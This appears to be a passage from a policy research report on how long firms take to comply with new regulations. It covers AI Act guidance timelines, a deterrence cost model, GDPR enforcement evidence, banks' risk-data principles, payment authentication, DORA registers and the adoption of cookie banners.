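The template mattered more for formal compliance than the code. Following the code is voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it meets its duties. But the Act requires the training summary to follow the AI Office's template, so a provider could not be sure before 24 July that its summary would be valid. It could start collecting the information earlier, since the Act already required a "sufficiently detailed" summary. Developers had also seen three drafts of the code, the first in November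 2024. And because the AI Office could not fine model providers until August 2026, they had about a year to correct mistakes.

High-risk systems depend on technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. If a firm follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, which would have given firms 15 months before the first high-risk duties. The standards were late, and legislators postponed the duties. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, even though providers of those models had received the final template only nine days before their duties began.

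### Whether less time led to later compliance

The table shows how long firms waited for final instructions and how long they then had to use them. For the Volcker Rule, the application date is the end of the period banks were given to conform.

| Duty | Final instructions | Application date | Days from enactment to instructions | Days from instructions to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, sites publishing their own pornography | 16 Jan 2025 | 17 Jan 2025 | 448 | 1 |
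| Online Safety Act, age checks on other pornography sites | 16 Jan 2025 | 25 Jul 2025 | 448 | 190 |
| Online Safety Act, illegal content | 16 Dec 2024 | 17 Mar 2025 | 417 | 91 |
| Online Safety Act, protection of children | 24 Apr 2025 | 25 Jul 2025 | 546 | 92 |
| AI Act, code for models | 10 Jul 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 392 | 23 |
| AI Act, training summary | 24 Jul 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 406 | 9 |
| Dodd-Frank, Volcker Rule | 10 Dec 2013 | 21 Jul 2015 | 1,238 | 588 |

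In every case, firms spent more than two thirds of the time between enactment and application waiting for final instructions. For the AI Act's training summary, the share was 98 percent.

We cannot tell from these cases whether firms that had less time complied later, because no one has measured compliance with all seven duties in the same way. Sites that publish their own pornography had one day to comply, and Ofcom reported in June 2025 that thousands of them had introduced checks. But we don't know how many sites had to introduce them, so we cannot compare this group with the sites that had six months.

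Comparisons among pornography sites suggest that other factors matter more than preparation time. Busy and little-visited sites in the UK received the same guidance on the same day, so they had equally long to prepare. By April 2026, about 90 percent of the busy sites had age checks, compared with at most a quarter of the little-visited ones.

Lavermicocca and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The German technical criteria they cite date from 2022, the French from 2024 and the British from 2025. They visited the same 154 sites from each country and found checks on seven when visiting from Germany, 38 from France and 69 from the UK. The country with the newest guidance had the most checks, but this does not mean that short notice helps, because the three countries also differ in their laws and in how actively they enforce them. Still, three years with detailed instructions did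 not by themselves produce much compliance in Germany.

Preparation time probably matters more when a firm has to build something itself. Eighteen of the 19 pornography services that Ofcom examined bought their age checks entirely from outside suppliers. A site can do this fairly quickly once it knows which methods the rules accept. An AI developer that kept poor records of its training data cannot buy the missing records, and would have needed to know what the template required before it trained the model.

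## Why a firm complies early, late or only on paper

Two firms with the same deadline and guidance can comply years apart, because delay may be profitable for one and costly for the other. One way to compare them is to ask, at regular intervals, whether a firm that has not complied would gain by waiting one more period.

### What a firm gains and loses by waiting

Waiting one more period pays if

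*c* + *w* > *p* × *F* + *L* + *R*

where:

- *c* is the running cost of complying for that period, including any revenue the firm would give up
- *w* is the value of waiting for clearer rules, since a firm that builds early may have to rebuild
- *p* is the added chance, because of this period's delay, that a regulator catches and punishes the firm
- *F* is the penalty, including legal costs
- *L* is the profit lost from customers who leave or refuse to sign
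- *R* is the extra cost of doing the work later and in a hurry

Because *p* covers only the added risk, a firm that has already broken a rule for two years may lose little by continuing for another three months. Before the application date *p* is zero, so a firm that complies early must have another reason, such as a customer's demands or fear of a rush. Firms also act on their own estimates of *p*, which may be far from its true value.

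The table applies the formula to a small website that tracks visitors without their permission and to a large platform with a regulator's team assigned to it. Each period is three months.

| | Small website | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost saved (*c*) | €600 | €20 million |
| Value of waiting for clearer rules (*w*) | €100 | €5 million |
| **Total gain from waiting** | **€700** | **€25 million** |
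| Added chance of punishment (*p*) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Penalty (*F*) | €20,000 | €300 million |
| Expected penalty (*p* × *F*) | €20 | €30 million |
| Lost customers (*L*) | €50 | €2 million |
| Dearer rush later (*R*) | €50 | €3 million |
| **Total cost of waiting** | **€120** | **€35 million** |
| Better choice | Wait | Comply |

Two of these hypothetical figures have a factual basis. noyb, a privacy group that files complaints against companies, reports in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that Spain's data protection authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, or one for every 40 complaints. At that rate, if the website has a 4 percent chance of drawing a complaint in a given quarter, its chance of a fine is about 0.1 percent. The platform's penalty is close to the €325 million that France's regulator fined Google over cookies in 2025, according to MLex.

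To make the website comply, the regulator would have to raise the chance of punishment thirtyfold, to 3 percent a quarter. It could instead threaten a fine of €600,000, but much of that threat would be empty because a small business cannot pay more than it has. A single business customer could do more than the regulator, because if a client worth €600 a quarter in profit insisted on compliance, the business would no longer save money by waiting.

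The platform would switch to waiting if *p* fell below about 6.7 percent, or if compliance cost it more than €30 million a quarter. Slow enforcement could also lead it to wait. If the fine arrived five years later and the platform discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, €300 million would be worth about €186 million today. The total cost of waiting would then be just under €24 million, slightly less than the gain.

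The same arithmetic explains why a firm may comply only on paper. Suppose the platform must publish a report on risks to children and change how it recommends videos to them. The report costs little, and the regulator would notice within days if it were missing. Changing the recommendations could cost the platform a lot of advertising revenue, and the regulator might need a long investigation to prove that the old ones broke the law. A platform that weighs the two duties separately will publish the report on time and leave the recommendations unchanged.

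The formula assumes that a firm can comply once it decides to, but even willing firms miss deadlines when their systems are hard to rebuild.

### Rare large fines or frequent small ones

The formula adapts an idea that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. In the essay, reprinted in 1974 as *Crime and Punishment*, Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

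*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment in money terms, *p* is the chance of conviction and *U* converts money into satisfaction. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, halving *p* and doubling *f* changes nothing, because the expected punishment stays the same. But catching offenders costs public money, while a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest way to deter them is to punish very few of them very heavily.

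GDPR enforcement somewhat resembles this policy. Only 1.3 percent of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, by noyb's count, but the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025*.

Evidence from other industries suggests that this approach works less well than Becker's calculation implies. *Regulation enforcement*, which uses data on mines from 2004 to 2009, found that higher penalties alone did not improve safety, but accidents fell significantly when inspections also became more frequent. *Certainty of Punishment* examined factory pollution under the American Clean Water Act. Where enforcement was already strong, increasing either the likelihood or the severity of punishment reduced pollution, though likelihood had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either could be counterproductive.

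In Becker's theory, offenders who respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size must like taking risks. A simpler explanation is that managers do not know how large the penalties are. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) described real pollution cases to officials at American firms and asked them to guess the fine. Of those who gave a figure, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

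### Duty, reputation and dialogue

Braithwaite and Makkai tested Becker's theory directly in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). They interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes, most of whom had the final say on important decisions. Each head estimated how likely the government was to discover repeated breaches, how likely it was then to impose each available sanction, and how serious that sanction would be. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied these answers, much as the formula above multiplies *p* and *F*, and compared the result with the homes' compliance records.

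The expected punishment did not explain which nursing homes complied. The study found partial support for an effect of the chance of detection, but none for the chance or severity of sanctions. The threat of sanctions worked no better on for-profit homes, or where compliance was cheap. Some managers admitted they were guessing the probabilities, which would make a real effect harder to find. Most managers were nurses by profession, with a strong sense of duty, so the result may not apply to an advertising company.

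In heavy industry too, Thornton and colleagues found that fear mattered less than deterrence theory predicts. They surveyed 233 firms about serious penalties against others in the same industry and state. Only 42 percent recognised the case they were asked about, but 63 percent had at some point acted after hearing of a penalty against another firm. Most of those that acted reviewed their environmental programme, and about a third of firms installed new equipment. Yet firms that saw a higher risk of detection and fines were not significantly more likely to have acted. They concluded that most firms already meant to comply, out of duty or concern for their reputation, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their procedures.

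If many firms are willing to comply, a regulator that begins with threats may waste money and goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, therefore proposed combining persuasion with sanctions. Braithwaite describes the method as a pyramid, in which the regulator starts at the bottom with advice and discussion and moves up to harsher measures only when milder ones fail. The approach still depends on a credible penalty, because firms cooperate with the milder measures partly to avoid the harsher ones.

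A regulator that follows this method has to distinguish firms that misunderstand a law from firms that ignore it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written before the GDPR was adopted, argues that information may be enough for firms that misunderstand the law, while those that ignore it need a real threat of fines. It quotes the legal scholar Julia Black's warning that "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option."

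Regulators seem to find it hard to respond to cooperation with leniency and to resistance with toughness. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how an agency had treated them during investigations, and found little evidence that it did this. Where it did, there was slight evidence that firms behaved better. A more conciliatory style improved firms' attitudes but not their behaviour. Black and Baldwin (2007) point to practical obstacles, including limited legal powers and the difficulty of coordinating several regulators. Both problems could arise in cross-border cases under the GDPR.

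*What Works* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) analysed 58 studies and found that only a combination of methods deterred companies consistently. Regulatory policies, which include inspections, had a significant effect on their own, but not in every type of study. Punitive sanctions had no significant effect on corporate crime at the company level across ten studies, according to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US government summary.

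Dialogue can also influence a firm that cares only about money. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe a model in which a regulator rarely inspects cooperative firms and watches uncooperative ones closely. Close supervision is expensive, so a firm will spend more on compliance to avoid it than the fine for a single breach would justify. For the platform, this would be another cost of waiting.

The evidence on online tracking fits deterrence better than duty. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy*, visited the same 525 popular websites from ten countries. On average, the sites made 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers for visitors in Germany or Spain than for visitors elsewhere. Brazil, South Korea and three of the other countries also require websites to get permission before tracking, but their regulators have done less to enforce the requirement. Companies acting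 mainly from a duty to obey the law would presumably have respected those laws too. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of enforcement from that of the law's content, because the only two countries studied that have strong enforcement are both in the EU.

### What privacy professionals think of fines

noyb surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals, many of whose firms would face the choice described here. It reports that 67.4 percent said a decision against their own company that included a fine would influence decision makers to comply more. For fines on other organisations, the figure was 61.5 percent. If these answers are accurate, a regulator with few staff could influence many firms by punishing one.

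The respondents are well placed to know what their managers worry about, but their answers are opinions about what would happen. The answers do not show how much a firm would change, how soon, or whether the change would last. A manager would count as "influenced" whether they ordered a new policy document or removed a profitable tracking tool. Privacy staff also have a reason to stress the power of fines, since fear of fines helps justify their budgets. noyb, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, summarised the results as "more fines = more compliance", but the survey did not measure compliance.

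In noyb's *DPO survey*, 74 percent of respondents said that an on-site investigation at an average company would find "relevant violations", although most thought the GDPR had improved how companies handle data.

Website data support part of the claim that firms respond to fines on others. Klaus Miller and two co-authors followed 29,735 websites for 32 months. HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein In Online Tracking* reports that the number of trackers fell after the French regulator fined Google €50 million in 2019, but later rebounded. A fine on one firm may therefore lead others to comply sooner without keeping them compliant.

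### Size, customers and rivals

A larger firm usually risks a larger fine, because the maximum often rises with turnover, but it may also lose more revenue by complying. Size alone does not determine which effect is greater. In Thornton and colleagues' survey, firms with at least 100 employees were significantly more likely to have acted on news of a penalty, possibly because they had staff to follow such news.

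Small firms can face higher costs relative to their income. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates that the law reduced weekly visits to 6,387 websites by about 5 percent after three months and 10 percent after 18. The smallest sites accounted for much of the decline. The losses grew as enforcement increased, not with the compliance deadline, which suggests many sites put off costly changes until regulators began enforcing the law.

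Other small firms try to comply but do the wrong things. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites interviews with 15 British technology start-ups whose efforts were often misdirected. Higher fines would do little to correct this, because these firms need clearer instructions.

Business customers can apply pressure much faster than a regulator because they can refuse to sign a contract. Peukert, Bechtold and Batikas tracked more than 110,000 websites and found that they reduced their connections to outside technology suppliers after the GDPR took effect. Most suppliers lost market share, while Google, the largest, gained it. The websites may have dropped suppliers they considered risky, but Google's gain does not show that they chose the most compliant supplier. Customers' demands can also lead to compliance only on paper, since a signed contract is easier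 to check than a supplier's systems. noyb (2026) writes that relationships between businesses often create the most GDPR paperwork.

Rivals give a firm another reason to wait. It may lose revenue to them if it complies first, and by waiting it can learn from the first punishment what the regulator will accept. Digiday's *‘The industry can’t say it hasn’t been warned’* describes media companies waiting for months to see whom regulators would punish under the GDPR, then scrambling to interpret the 2019 decision against Google.

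Waiting is also safer when many other firms are doing the same. Suppose 100 firms would each save €100,000 a year by breaking a rule, and the regulator can fine five offenders a year €1 million each. If all 100 break the rule, each has a 5 percent chance of a fine and an expected penalty of €50,000, so none has a reason to change. If only 20 break it, the chance rises to 25 percent and the expected penalty to €250,000, so those 20 would do better to comply. At 50 offenders, the expected penalty equals the saving. An industry could therefore remain mostly compliant or mostly non-compliant under the same law, regulator and fine.

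Firms that prefer to comply also watch what happens to their competitors. Thornton and colleagues suggest that penalties reassure these firms that rivals are not gaining by cheating. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as the government caught and punished the 5 percent.

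## Building the systems: why supervised banks still miss deadlines

A firm that wants to comply may still miss a deadline because its systems take years to rebuild. Banks offer the best evidence on this part of the delay because supervisors inspect them regularly and can ask about a project's progress. A large bank therefore has little hope of falling behind unnoticed.

### The risk-data principles

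When the financial crisis began in 2007, many large banks could not add up their risks properly because their data sat in incompatible systems. In January 2013 the Basel Committee issued its principles on risk data, which bankers call BCBS 239. There are 11 principles for banks and three for supervisors (Kutler 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*). The topics for banks include governance, computer systems, and the accuracy and speed of risk reports. By 2012, regulators had designated 30 banks as important to the global financial system. These banks had until January 2016 to comply.

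| Date of the data | Who judged | Banks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Banks | 30 | 10 expected to miss the deadline |
| 2014 | Banks | 31 | 14 expected to miss the deadline |
| January 2016 (deadline) | Supervisors | 30 | 1 fully compliant |
| 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 fully compliant |
| End of 2018 | Supervisors | 34 | 0 fully compliant |
| June 2022 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 fully compliant |

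Banks were far too optimistic about meeting the deadline. In the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013), a third of them said they would be late, mainly because of large computer projects that would take several years. The share had risen to 45 percent by the Committee's *Second progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015). When the data firm Markit surveyed 29 banks, only 17 percent expected to meet the deadline, according to Risk.net's *Big banks expect to miss Basel risk data deadline*. Banks may have been more candid with a company that had no power over them, but the two surveys may also have covered different banks.

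A month before the deadline, the Basel Committee expected only "some banks" to miss it (*Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles*, 2015). After supervisors took over scoring compliance, the Committee found that only one bank had complied in time (*Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*, 2017). The Basel Committee (2018) reported that most banks made "at best, marginal progress" during 2017.

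The number of fully compliant banks then fell from three to none. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) attributes this partly to banks' closer analysis of their own data and to the wider scope of their projects. Some supervisors had also raised their expectations, so a bank could lose its top rating without its systems getting any worse.

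It is also a severe measure, because a bank must get the highest of four ratings on all 11 principles. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), which found the two compliant banks, also reports that most banks were largely or fully compliant across the principles, where "largely" means that only minor work remained. The 2022 result therefore shows that almost no bank had finished nearly six and a half years after the deadline, but it does not mean that 29 of the world's biggest banks had unusable risk data.

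Banks' later forecasts were not much more accurate. In the 2019 assessment, 29 of 34 banks expected to comply by the end of 2021. The Committee described most banks as expecting to comply "fully or in large part". Many probably did comply in large part, but hardly any had complied fully by June 2022.

That is still the latest count. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, describes continuing problems with old systems and divided responsibilities but gives no new ratings.

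### From the text of a rule to a working system

Suppose a banking group's board wants to know by tomorrow morning how much the group would lose if a certain airline went bankrupt. The group's Frankfurt office has lent money to the airline, its London office trades fuel derivatives with the airline, and a smaller bank it bought ten years ago holds some of the airline's bonds. Each of the three has its own software and lists the airline under a different code.

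The bank's lawyers and risk managers first have to decide what the principles require, such as whether the bank must be able to produce a particular figure overnight or only in its monthly report. Davidson reports in *Banks falling behind on Basel risk data principles* that banks complained early on that the principles were not specific enough. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a detailed guide to its expectations only in May 2024, more than eight years after the deadline. Kutler quotes consultants at EY who found that banks still interpreted the principles in several ways and that many had "taken shortcuts where possible".

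Next comes a gap analysis, in which staff compare what the systems can do with what the rule requires. They have to trace each number for the airline back to the loan or trade it came from, which bankers call establishing its data lineage. *Risk data aggregation*, a practitioner's post on Finextra, says few people knew how to do this work. It also describes banks adopting narrower definitions of risk data as the deadline approached, which made the gap look smaller but could leave the airline's bonds, for example, out of the project.

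The project then needs a budget. In its 2023 report, the Basel Committee found that banks' programmes often had too little money and too little attention from directors. This is unsurprising, since a bank earns nothing extra in a normal year from being able to produce the airline figure overnight.

Most of the time probably goes into changing old systems. The Committee does not report how many months each step takes, but its reports repeatedly cite old systems as a cause of delay. In 2019 supervisors rated nine banks materially non-compliant on data architecture and computer systems, which most of the other principles depend on. The work is slow partly because the projects depend on one another. The London office cannot send usable figures to the group until every office has adopted a common code for the airline, and the group cannot switch off an old database while another office still relies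 on it. If a report needs ten such projects and each has an independent 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent.

In the meantime, employees can copy the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. The Committee found extensive use of such workarounds in 2013. They let a bank produce the required report, and so formally comply, years before the system meant to generate it works.

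Suppliers can help, but they also add problems. According to the 2020 report, some banks could not ensure that data from outsourced processes was accurate, complete and on time. The Basel Committee's 2026 newsletter mentions that suitable data lineage products are hard to find.

Testing shows whether the system works when the bank needs it. Some supervisors hold "fire drills", in which a bank has to produce risk figures for an imaginary crisis. The pandemic was an unplanned test, because supervisors wanted more detailed figures more often, and some banks had to go back to compiling them by hand.

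The last step is an audit, first by the bank's own staff and then by its supervisor, and it can force the bank to start the project again. The 2023 report describes banks that considered themselves fully compliant, in some cases for several assessment rounds, while running multi-year programmes to repair their data. Most had read the principles narrowly. A decision the lawyers made in the first months of a project could therefore lead to a failed audit many years later.

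### Hard engineering or weak pressure

Supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters or required an independent review. They very rarely limited dividends or demanded extra capital, even from banks that had made little progress, and some countries never made the principles binding. Banks could therefore expect only a small penalty for waiting another quarter. Those that underfunded their programmes were making the calculation described in the previous section, even if they told their supervisors that old software was the problem. Their delays don't show that a willing bank needs ten years to do this work.

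Still, weak pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Between 2017 and 2019, banks made substantial progress on governance, which they can improve by appointing managers and writing policies, while data architecture remained the main obstacle. The same supervisors were applying the same pressure to both, which suggests that the engineering caused a good part of the delay. By 2022, however, the average governance rating had slipped slightly, and one bank had received the lowest possible mark.

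The ECB has since become more insistent. Its *Supervisory priorities* (2024) listed repairing risk data among the main tasks for 2025 to 2027. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB plans more inspections for 2026 to 2028, some aimed at severe problems it has found before. The ECB (2026) also warned that it may impose binding requirements or take enforcement action when a bank is slow to fix a problem.

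A fall in the number of open findings may not mean that banks have fixed anything. The ECB planned to start reviewing its stock of them in October 2026, and Starling Insights reports that supervisors will be able to drop or simplify findings with little impact.

### Authentication of online payments

Banks and shops adopted the EU's rules on online payments much faster, although they too missed the deadline, which was 14 September 2019. The rules require strong customer authentication, which means a payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone.

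An online card payment passes from the shop to the shop's bank, then through a card network to the customer's bank. Every firm in this chain had to change how it handled payments, according to The Payments Association (2021), a British industry group. A bank that was ready early could do little with its new system until the shops were ready too.

The technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2018) warned 11 months before the deadline that card issuers would struggle to introduce fingerprint or face checks in time. Not every customer had a suitable phone, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) had ruled that the number and security code printed on a card did not count as something only the customer knows. The warning was largely right. In October 2019 the EBA set the end of 2020 as the new target, and national authorities delayed enforcement until then. Several countries then phased it in. Full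 enforcement began in Spain on 1 March 2021, in Germany two weeks later, in Italy in April, in France in May and in Ireland on 1 July.

By April 2021, 19 months after the original deadline, adoption was high by every measure the EBA collected. Financial Institutions News' *EBA reports on industry readiness for SCA* (2021) gives the figures:

| Measure | Share in the EU, April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Shops able to support authentication | 99% |
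| Cards set up for it | 94% |
| Authentication requests that complied, reported by shops' banks | 92% |
| Card payments that complied, reported by customers' banks | 87% |
| Customers enrolled | 82% |

The top row comes closest to measuring formal compliance, because a shop can support authentication without using it for every payment. The payment figures are better evidence of what firms did, but the EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* cautions that some firms misread the reporting instructions, and that countries with many cross-border payments could look less compliant than they were. The EBA (2021) also found that some countries lagged behind the rest.

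The rule seems to have achieved much of its purpose. Between December 2020 and April 2021, the number of fraudulent payments fell by about 50 percent in data from customers' banks and 40 percent in data from shops' banks, according to the EBA (2022). Some of that fall may be seasonal, since people shop more in December. But the *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found authentication effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. Criminals increasingly trick customers into making the payment themselves.

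Enforcement caused some payments to fail. Payments Industry Intelligence's *SCA* reports that the consultancy CMSPI estimated an average failure rate of 26 percent in the EU. CMSPI advises retailers, who had an interest in a high estimate, but even a much lower rate would explain why shops did not want to move first.

The UK took longer still, with full compliance due on 14 March 2022, two and a half years after the original EU date. In December 2021 its banks and payment firms were largely ready and the main worry was small shops, according to Financial IT's *The UK Will Be Ready for SCA From a Compliance Perspective* (2021).

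### DORA and the supplier registers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to complete a fairly simple filing task and do much harder work on their systems. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors can use to find suppliers that many firms depend on.

Before the law applied, European supervisors held a trial in which firms submitted registers listing more than 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 suppliers. According to EY, most of the registers were incomplete, and only 6.5 percent passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the others failed no more than five checks, so about 53 percent of all the registers passed at least 111. As with the 11 banking principles, judging firms by whether they passed everything made most of them look much further from compliance than they were.

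Making a firm's systems resilient takes longer than correcting a missing code in a register, which can be done within days. In November 2026, 22 months after DORA began to apply, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's annual review had found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders and that nearly three quarters had received poor scores. These findings suggest that filing a register is a poor indicator of the condition of a bank's systems. They do not measure the rate of non-compliance with DORA, because a supervisor can find a weakness at a bank that meets most of its legal duties.

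Some of those systems belong to other companies. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA incident report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). A bank cannot rebuild a cloud provider's software, though it can renegotiate the contract or change supplier.

### Why some rules take months and others years

The payment rule required one change at a known point in a transaction, and the customer's bank could reject the transaction without it. Before enforcement, a shop that added authentication risked losing customers at the checkout, but once banks started refusing unauthenticated payments, a shop lost sales by waiting. Some national authorities applied the rule to large payments first and then to progressively smaller ones, as Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2021* describes, so an unprepared shop could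 notice the problem before it lost most of its revenue.

Nobody rejects a bank's risk report in this way. If the total leaves out the airline's bonds, it still looks normal, and the error may go unnoticed until the airline fails or an inspector traces the figures.

| | Payment authentication | Risk-data principles | DORA supplier register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm must change | One step in each payment | Data spread over many systems | A list of contracts |
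| Who can reject a failure | The customer's bank, immediately | The supervisor, after an inspection | The supervisor, after data checks |
| Date of the figure | 19 months after the deadline | 77 months after the deadline | Before the deadline |
| Share complying | 82–99%, depending on the measure | 6% | 6.5% |

The last row compares very different standards, so the size of the gap means little. The three rules also differ in how hard regulators pushed. But the pattern fits the British pornography sites, most of which bought a ready-made age check and installed it at the entrance. It is reasonable to expect a delay of several months to two and a half years for a rule of this kind when many firms have to change together. A delay of five years or more is plausible when a firm has to reconcile data across its whole business, especially if the penalty for lateness is small.

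Regulators now seem to expect banks to need more time. The Basel Committee allowed three years for its risk-data principles. The ECB is preparing a single system for the statistics that euro-area banks report, with a public consultation in 2027, a one-year pilot from 2030 and a deadline in 2031, according to RegTech Analyst's *ECB sets 2031 deadline for unified bank reporting*.

### Whether banks are a guide to software firms

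Software firms could reasonably object that banks are a special case. A large bank may have decades-old programs, systems left over from several mergers, and subsidiaries in dozens of countries. A young AI company wrote most of its software recently, employs the people who wrote it, and can release a new version within days. It should be faster than a bank at changing one product, such as by adding a notice or a reporting form.

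The objection is weaker for duties that depend on data. One bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 case studies kept its information in several "data lakes", a fairly modern way of storing large amounts of raw data. Different parts of the group managed them differently, so the bank's data was still fragmented. Firms with newer software can also underfund projects, have inattentive directors and read the rules narrowly. In the payments case, UK banks were largely ready by the end of 2021, but small shops, which no financial supervisor was watching, were not.

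Continuous supervision should also make banks comply faster than software firms, which partly offsets the disadvantage of their old systems, but it is impossible to tell from these cases by how much. AI tools may shorten the rebuilding work for both, although the Basel Committee wrote in January 2026 that banks' use of them for risk data was at an early stage and depended on already having good data.

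The comparison with banks is therefore most useful when made separately for each duty. An AI developer can write a copyright policy in weeks, but tracing where each part of a training set came from is much more like the data-lineage work that banks still find difficult.

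## How websites adopted the GDPR's consent rules after the deadline

Most European websites took years to offer visitors a simple way to refuse tracking, even though adding a button to a website is much easier than rebuilding a bank's data systems. The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law older than the GDPR, requires a site to get consent before it stores cookies, unless the site cannot work without them. Cookies are small files that can identify a visitor's browser. Since 25 May 2018, the consent has also had to meet the GDPR's definition, which requires that people have a free choice. Most regulators take this to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting.

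### The rush in May 2018

For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018), Degeling, Utz and colleagues repeatedly visited the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,759 sites in all. Their software looked for privacy policies in 24 languages, and they manually checked the sites where it found none.

| | January 2018 | End of May 2018 | Further change, June to November |
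|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% | +0.9 points |
| Sites with a cookie notice | 46.1% | 62.1% | +1.1 points |

Firms had two years to prepare, but half of the websites updated their policies in the last few weeks before the deadline. Another 118 sites, whose policies had not changed since early 2016, updated them in the month after the deadline. Of the 1,281 sites that had no policy in January, 931 still had none at the end of May.

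Websites changed their conduct little after adopting the new documents. Degeling and colleagues found that sites used about 3.5 outside tracking services on average in January, with no significant change after the deadline. Only 37 sites had started to wait for explicit consent before tracking. However, Peukert, Bechtold and Batikas studied a much larger set of sites and found fewer connections to outside suppliers, so there was probably some reduction that the smaller study could not detect.

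### Six years of reject buttons

Dimova and colleagues extended the record to 2024 by reconstructing old cookie banners from two web archives. HTTPArchive stores what a browser receives when it loads a page, but it sometimes lacks the files that a banner supplier sends, so the researchers fetched those from the Wayback Machine. They then loaded each old page in a browser while blocking any contact with the live web. They selected up to 500 sites in each of 30 countries: the EU's 27 members, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

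Of the 11,364 sites, 2,479 had a detectable banner throughout the period. In September 2018, 73 of these (2.94 percent) offered both an "accept" and a "reject" option. By September 2024, 760 (30.66 percent) did. The share grew fastest during 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024.

The software captured only 53 percent of the banners on 500 sites that the researchers checked by hand. The missed banners came from many different suppliers, so the gaps are less likely to have distorted the trend. But the 2,479 sites had all put up a banner by September 2018, so the curve leaves out every site that added one later.

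The software's published error rates also cannot be used to correct the curve, because its errors on these sites must have been different. If it had detected only 65 percent of missing reject buttons, the published rate, it could not have found them missing from nearly all banners, as it did in 2018.

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* reports a hand count from visits to 1,009 European websites, made through a Paris connection in December 2024. Of the banners seen, 60.6 percent had both buttons on the first page, about twice the share in the archive study three months earlier. The visitor's location explains little of the gap, since the figure from New York was 57.6 percent. The choice of sites and the software's errors probably explain more of it.

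The same paper compares its result with earlier studies:

| Year of data | Websites visited | Banners with both buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,000 in the EU | 3.2% |
| 2019 | 680 in Europe | 11.8% |
| 2020 | 17,737 in Europe | 8% |
| 2021 | 389 in Germany | 15.3% |
| 2022 | The same 389 in Germany | 47.8% |
| 2022 | 10,127 in and outside the EU | 32.4% |
| 2024 | 1,009 in Europe | 60.6% |

Only the German rows cover the same sites over time, so the table does not show a single trend. Still, every study before 2022 found both buttons on fewer than one banner in six. On these figures, the share of banners with both buttons passed one half between 2022 and the end of 2024, roughly four to six and a half years after the deadline.

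Websites made smaller changes sooner. *Trends in Privacy Dialog Design after the GDPR* followed news sites for 18 months from 2018. On the European sites, the share of banners with any way to opt out, even one hidden in a settings menu, rose from about 40 to 75 percent. Pre-ticked consent boxes also became rare quickly. About half of banners had them in two 2019 studies, compared with 2 percent in 2022. In between, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

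### What a reject button leaves out

Dimova and colleagues used the presence of a reject button as a proxy for compliance because software can detect the button and regulators mostly agree that the law requires it. Italy's regulator, however, wrote that a visitor's first action on a site may only give consent, not refuse it, so a missing reject button is less clearly a breach there.

A larger problem is that a site can display a reject button and still track visitors. Berens, Bohlender and colleagues (*Cookie disclaimers*, 2024) examined 376 of Germany's leading websites and found that over 70 percent used non-essential cookies without the visitor's explicit consent. Only 17 percent let visitors refuse in one click and avoided designs that steered them towards accepting.

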